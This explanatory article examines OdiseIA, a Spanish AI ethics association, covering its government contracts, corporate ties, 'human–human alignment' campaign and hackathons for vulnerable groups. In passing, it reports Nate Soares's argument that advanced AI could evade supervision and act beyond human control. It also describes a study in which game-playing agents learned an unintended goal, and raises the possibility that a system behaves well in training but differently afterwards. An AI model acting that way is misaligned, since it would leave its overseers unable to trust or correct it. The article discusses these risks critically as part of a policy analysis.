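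OdiseIA's summary of her testimony gives the subject, the social importance of AI and how to govern it, but none of her recommendations.

OdiseIA's clearest position on the AI Act is still its complaint, in the 2022 GuIA guide, that the draft gave no specific guarantees to the people affected. The criticism was substantial, but OdiseIA made it before winning the seal contract and directed it at the EU rather than at its client, the Spanish government.

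The Spanish bill and the delay to the Act would be better tests, because OdiseIA's partners have money at stake in both. Companies that build AI tend to like a delay, while consultancies may lose work when their clients stop hurrying to comply. The Goteo appeal promises "practical and realistic policies" from the new foundation, a phrase vague enough to fit either position.

### Is OdiseIA independent?

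OdiseIA calls itself Spain's "largest independent, non-profit association linked to AI ethics". "Independent" is fair if it means that no company, party or ministry owns OdiseIA, but much less convincing if it means that OdiseIA can criticise the government and the technology industry without risking its income.

An order in BOE (2024) bars members of the government's International AI Advisory Council from providing services to the digital ministry or having a contract with it when they take up their posts. The rule doesn't apply to OdiseIA, which won its contract in an open tender and never joined the council as an association. But it shows that the ministry sees a contract as a threat to independent advice.

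OdiseIA's links to companies are just as close. Google, Microsoft and PwC sponsored GuIA, and Google.org supports OdiseIA's work on vulnerable groups. Deloitte was its partner on the seal and backs the university chair that Salazar leads. Salazar is co-founder and joint chief executive of Raight.ai, which works on responsible AI projects in several countries, so she has a commercial interest in the subject she advises the public on.

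These interests differ, since Google and Microsoft have reasons to want light rules, whereas a consultancy earns more when rules are complicated. But none of them gains much from a simple ban, which leaves little to build or advise on. So if the money does affect OdiseIA's advice, the most likely effect is that it too often recommends careful use when it should say "don't build this". This is a prediction from the incentives, and nothing here shows that anyone at OdiseIA has changed their advice for a client.

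There is also a good case for OdiseIA's involvement. People who have worked with small companies are more likely to notice when a requirement that looks clear in the Official Journal could confuse a startup with six employees. Officials may also listen more to someone who helps them solve a problem than to someone who only writes about it. OdiseIA also needs other sources of money, since its appeal to the public raised almost nothing.

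I would find this case more persuasive if OdiseIA published the terms of its work. It could disclose its share of the seal contract, list its leaders' business interests next to their public statements, and explain who steps aside when a sponsor or a related company might benefit. It could still take contracts while doing this.

### IA Ciudadana and the public observatory

IA Ciudadana, a coalition of Spanish civil society organisations, has tried to influence the same officials from outside. Since 2022, more than 40 organisations have urged the government in open letters to put rights, transparency and inclusion first when public bodies use algorithms.

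One of their demands was an official observatory in which civil society would have a formal role. SEDIA met IA Ciudadana in September 2022 and May 2023 and promised to develop this body, OBISAL, which was already part of the ENIA and was to work under AESIA. People understandably confuse OBISAL with OdiseIA, because its official English name on the government's España Digital page, *Observatory on the Social and Ethical Impact of Algorithms*, differs from OdiseIA's by little more than "Algorithms" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

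The campaigners also want a public register that describes how each automated system used by the administration works and how officials tested it. They want access to the source code too. Ministries have refused such requests on grounds ranging from intellectual property to national security, forcing campaigners to appeal and then go to court. SEDIA has been more open than most, and published the code of Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app.

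OdiseIA's work for the government has mostly concerned AI that companies sell. Of the 12 systems in the sandbox, only a transcription tool for Galicia's emergency line clearly served a public body. IA Ciudadana concentrates on the state's own systems, which OdiseIA would find most awkward to criticise because the state is its client.

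## How does OdiseIA see the risks of AI, and what does it do for vulnerable groups?

OdiseIA's leaders think that AI does harm mainly when people use it badly, and that giving it up would also be dangerous. Salazar worries about bias and unprepared companies, but also worries that fear will keep society from using a technology it needs. Since October 2026, OdiseIA has campaigned for "human–human alignment", the idea that people should agree on values and limits before they ask machines to follow them.

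This view works well for many of the harms AI already causes, but it helps much less with the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. OdiseIA didn't mention that possibility when it launched the campaign. OdiseIA's most visible work for vulnerable groups is a hackathon, held in 2025 and 2026, which has rewarded some good early-stage ideas.

### From washing machine to assistant

In her founding essay for the Fundación Pablo VI, Salazar compared AI to the printing press and the washing machine. She wrote that AI could analyse far more data than a person and sometimes reach better-founded conclusions, but that it couldn't yet put a decision in context or supply the ethics. Humans had to do both and keep the final say. She also wrote that our decisions now would determine whether the future is "apocalyptic" or inclusive.

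Her latest book, *Ya están aquí* ("They're Already Here"; Salazar, 2026), is about AI assistants that act on a person's behalf. In her publisher's summary, you wake up to find that an assistant has rearranged your diary, answered messages and prepared decisions in your name. The summary describes AI as changing from a tool into "a presence" that can act for us. It also puts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and the technological singularity (a point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow) on the horizon.

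This is very different from a washing machine, although publishers like to make books sound dramatic. It also makes the "final say" harder to rely on. If an assistant shows you three of your forty emails and drafts the replies, you still press "send", but the assistant has made most of the choices.

Salazar doesn't think these assistants feel anything. In a December 2026 interview with the news agency EFE, headlined "No AI loves you; it only calculates you", she warned people not to mistake simulated empathy for emotion, as Baena reported. This is good advice for anyone who confides in a chatbot. But a chess program has no feelings either and still beats nearly everyone, so a system's lack of feelings is little evidence of how dangerous it is.

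Benjamins seems to agree with Salazar on the main points but prefers a calmer tone. Both contributed to *Inteligencia artificial*, a magazine issue by Fernández Fernández, Benjamins and colleagues. Salazar asked whether a robot could be capable of love, while Benjamins, who is Dutch, called for "a little Dutch sobriety" amid the alarm over generative AI.

When MIT Sloan Management Review asked its panel on responsible AI whether organisations were doing enough to manage AI's risks, Salazar, one of OdiseIA's leaders, disagreed. She thought some technology companies and heavily regulated industries had made a start, but most organisations were still at an early stage. In her view, they lacked accepted standards and people who understood both AI and risk management, and they underestimated how complex the problem was.

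Her answer doesn't fit well with her worry about fear. If AI is spreading faster than organisations can manage it, as she told the panel, then some hesitation is useful. If nobody on a hospital's staff can test a diagnostic tool, the hospital is sensible to wait a year, even if it looks timid.

### Is it dangerous not to use AI?

Spain had a lively debate in September 2026 about whether AI could wipe out humanity. In an article for EFE on 20 September, Mayo (2026) asked four AI scientists whether the risk was real. Two days later SMC Spain (2026), a service that connects journalists with scientists, published *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative*, about a briefing on whether warnings of extinction were science or marketing.

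In her interview with Casado, published on the same day as Mayo's article, Salazar predicted that humanity will disappear if it *doesn't* use AI. She argued that the world can't deal with global problems like climate change and health crises without the best technology.

She is right that caution can do harm. If an AI system could find a drug two years sooner, a two-year delay would harm the patients who needed the drug, and they would never know. Regulators and the press notice the victims of a bad system much more easily.

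But the claim about extinction is hard to defend. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI that doesn't share our values at 1 in 10. So by his estimates, even if AI removed the first two risks, it would add more risk (10 percentage points) than it took away (about 3.4).

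Someone who thinks the risk from AI is only 1% would get the opposite result if they also believed that AI would remove most other risks. That second belief is doubtful, because AI may help people design dangerous pathogens as well as vaccines. The disagreement therefore depends on estimates of how dangerous advanced AI is and how much it would help.

It also depends on which AI we're talking about. A program that predicts protein shapes can help develop drugs without running anybody's life or making plans of its own. You can want hospitals to use such programs and still want companies to stop building systems that outthink humans. Salazar's argument is strong against people who reject AI altogether, but few of the researchers who warn about extinction hold that view.

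### Human–human alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In its press release of 5 October 2026, OdiseIA argues that people must first align with one another, agreeing on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future they want, before they can build a "human–AI alliance".

The idea goes back to OdiseIA's founding essay, which Salazar ended by suggesting that we guide AI and teach it our ethics, if we can claim to have any.

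There is a strong case for it, because someone has to decide what even a perfectly obedient machine should do. If the public doesn't, the developer will by default. The insurer in the earlier hiring example had to choose between equal error rates for men and women and equal shares of interviews. Engineers can't settle that choice by improving the software, because it's a disagreement about fairness.

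People's values also differ more than a company in one country may notice. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million answers from around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. People generally preferred to save the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. A car maker that copied the average answer would impose it on those countries. Salazar's research group at CEU San Pablo, which takes a multicultural approach to AI ethics, works on this kind of problem.

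The main objection is that agreeing on values doesn't make a machine follow them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the normative problem of deciding which values an AI system should have from the technical problem of reliably building those values into it. Human–human alignment addresses only the normative problem.

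Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained AI agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents mostly ran past it to the right-hand end. The researchers had rewarded the agents for reaching the coin, which was the intended goal, but the agents had learned to run right.

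Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, thinks a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. He argues that advanced AI could set its own goals, evade supervision, improve itself and build automated infrastructure that needs no humans, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Sombría predicción de cómo y cuándo la IA extinguirá a la humanidad* (2026). He puts the chance that we have less than ten years left at over 50%. Many researchers think that is far too high, but the objection doesn't depend on his estimate, only on the possibility that a system behaves well in training and differently afterwards.

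OdiseIA could reply that it never offered agreement as a complete solution, since it also asks for supervision and for human values "from the design itself". This is fair, but OdiseIA doesn't explain in the release how designers would achieve that.

The second reply is better. If people can agree on limits, they can agree not to build systems that nobody knows how to control. Soares wants this kind of agreement, a halt to the race towards superhuman AI, so human–human alignment could in principle lead to the policy he favours. People would need to agree only on that limit, and they might manage it even if they disagree about religion or taxes.

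I doubt that OdiseIA has this in mind. It opens the release by declaring that using AI is "no longer an option" but a part of life, so the question is how to live with it. In 2019 Salazar asked whether we should let algorithms make important decisions on their own. The two positions are compatible, because a society can accept AI in general and refuse some uses of it. But the emphasis has moved from whether to use AI to how to use it, which makes it harder to argue for stopping.

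The word "before" is also a problem. People have argued about values for thousands of years, and AI companies won't wait for them to finish. Some technical work is useful whichever values prevail, because almost everyone wants a system that tells its operators the truth and lets them switch it off. Researchers should do this work while the debate continues.

OdiseIA's position on loss of control is unclear. It doesn't mention the subject in the October release. Salazar's 2019 essay treats machine autonomy as a permission that humans can withhold, and her answer to the MIT panel is about how companies manage risk. She often speaks in public and may well have discussed loss of control elsewhere, and a book that covers the singularity can hardly avoid it. OdiseIA wants "less paralysing fear", but it would be more convincing if it explained which fears it thinks are mistaken.

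### What OdiseIA4Human plans to do

OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good have announced four activities for the campaign:

- a report on how AI may affect work between 2027 and 2030, with a look ahead to 2035
- a competition to invent a future profession that combines human abilities and AI, which will absorb the existing GENIA awards run by Salazar's university chair and Deloitte
- an international summit on 23 February 2027, which will include the competition's finalists
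- an open international community for people who want to contribute to responsible AI

None of these plans is a way of reaching agreement on values. Two are mostly about jobs, and the release ends with the slogan "Building the future of work". The summit or the community could become a place to settle disagreements, but OdiseIA would have to decide who takes part, how they resolve conflicts and what happens to the result.

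There is a small precedent from 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. The exercise covered only one country and one company, and training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Still, the procedure did turn public proposals into a trained model, and OdiseIA could try something similar in Spain fairly cheaply.

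### cAIre and the first hackathon

OdiseIA also tries to show what AI can do for people who often miss out on new technology. It researches the subject in cAIre, its project with Google.org, and has held two hackathons, where teams develop an idea quickly and present it to a jury. The Fundación Pablo VI hosted both hackathons but doesn't link the winning projects to cAIre's research in its reports.

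The first hackathon ran from 25 to 27 February 2025. Salazar wanted OdiseIA to go beyond research and help the teams put their ideas into practice, according to the Fundación Pablo VI. The teams, which ranged from engineering students to experienced professionals, had already worked on their ideas for a month. At the hackathon they improved them, took classes on accessibility, security, ethics and regulation, and then had three minutes each to convince the jury.

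First prize went to Dilo fácil ("Say it simply"), a tool that makes Spanish bureaucratic language readable and explains how to complete a procedure. Second prize went to a system that helps people with an illness track their condition, and third prize to an assistant that tells migrants which paperwork they need.

Dilo fácil addresses a real problem, and a language model is well suited to it. But its users are the people least able to spot its mistakes. If an official letter gives someone ten working days to appeal, and the simple version changes this to "ten days" or leaves the deadline out, the reader can't check it against the original, which they couldn't understand. A three-minute pitch can't show how often this happens, so the team would need to test the tool on hundreds of real letters and with people who find such letters difficult.

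### The 2026 hackathon

The second hackathon, held from 23 to 25 February 2026, was bigger. It attracted more than 200 proposals, according to the Fundación Pablo VI, and about 40 teams took part in the final days. The jury had planned six prizes but gave nine because of ties.

The winner was Aula+, a tool for classrooms with autistic pupils. Teachers record everyday situations, and the system looks for patterns in the surroundings that come before a pupil becomes distressed or does well. It then suggests how to prepare, and the teacher decides what to do. According to the Fundación Pablo VI's account of the prizes, the tool is meant to keep this knowledge in the school when a teacher leaves.

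This is a modest and sensible use of AI, and it keeps a human in charge, but with few cases to learn from, the system could mistake chance for a pattern. For example, a pupil might have six bad afternoons in 20 school days, three of them on the five days when the timetable changed. That much overlap would happen by chance about 13% of the time. If the system checks ten unrelated triggers with similar numbers, it has roughly a three in four chance of finding at least one false pattern. It should show teachers how many cases each suggestion is based on.

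Aula+ would also handle sensitive data about children, and its legal position depends on how it collects that data. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Notes typed by a teacher fall outside the ban, but a later version that used a camera to detect distress might fall under it. The same question applies to another finalist, which examined teenagers' moods to prevent depression.

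Several teams addressed loneliness among older people. One proposed a personal assistant robot and another an app for joining group outings. Salazar's warning about simulated affection counts in favour of the app, since it leads to human company. A robot may still be better than nothing for someone who can't leave the house.

The 2026 programme gave some space to organisations that work with vulnerable groups, which OdiseIA's first board and its guide for companies had lacked. Fundación ONCE, which promotes the inclusion of people with disabilities, joined a panel with HelpAge and the children's charity Aldeas Infantiles. Benjamins also took part, as a board member of Flowminder, a foundation that uses data such as mobile phone records in humanitarian work. Speaking on a panel is a start, but it involves these organisations less than helping to choose the problems or test the tools would.

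Few hackathon projects continue after the event, so the support that follows matters more than the prize. The nine winners of 2026 were to receive training and guidance from company professionals. Benjamins urged them to turn their ideas into social enterprises and told the audience they were all responsible for the projects' success.

The 2025 winners would be the first test of that. All three were at an early stage when they won, and the Fundación Pablo VI's two reports on the 2026 event don't cover what became of them. OdiseIA could publish a short annual list of which projects are still running, how many people use them and why the others stopped.
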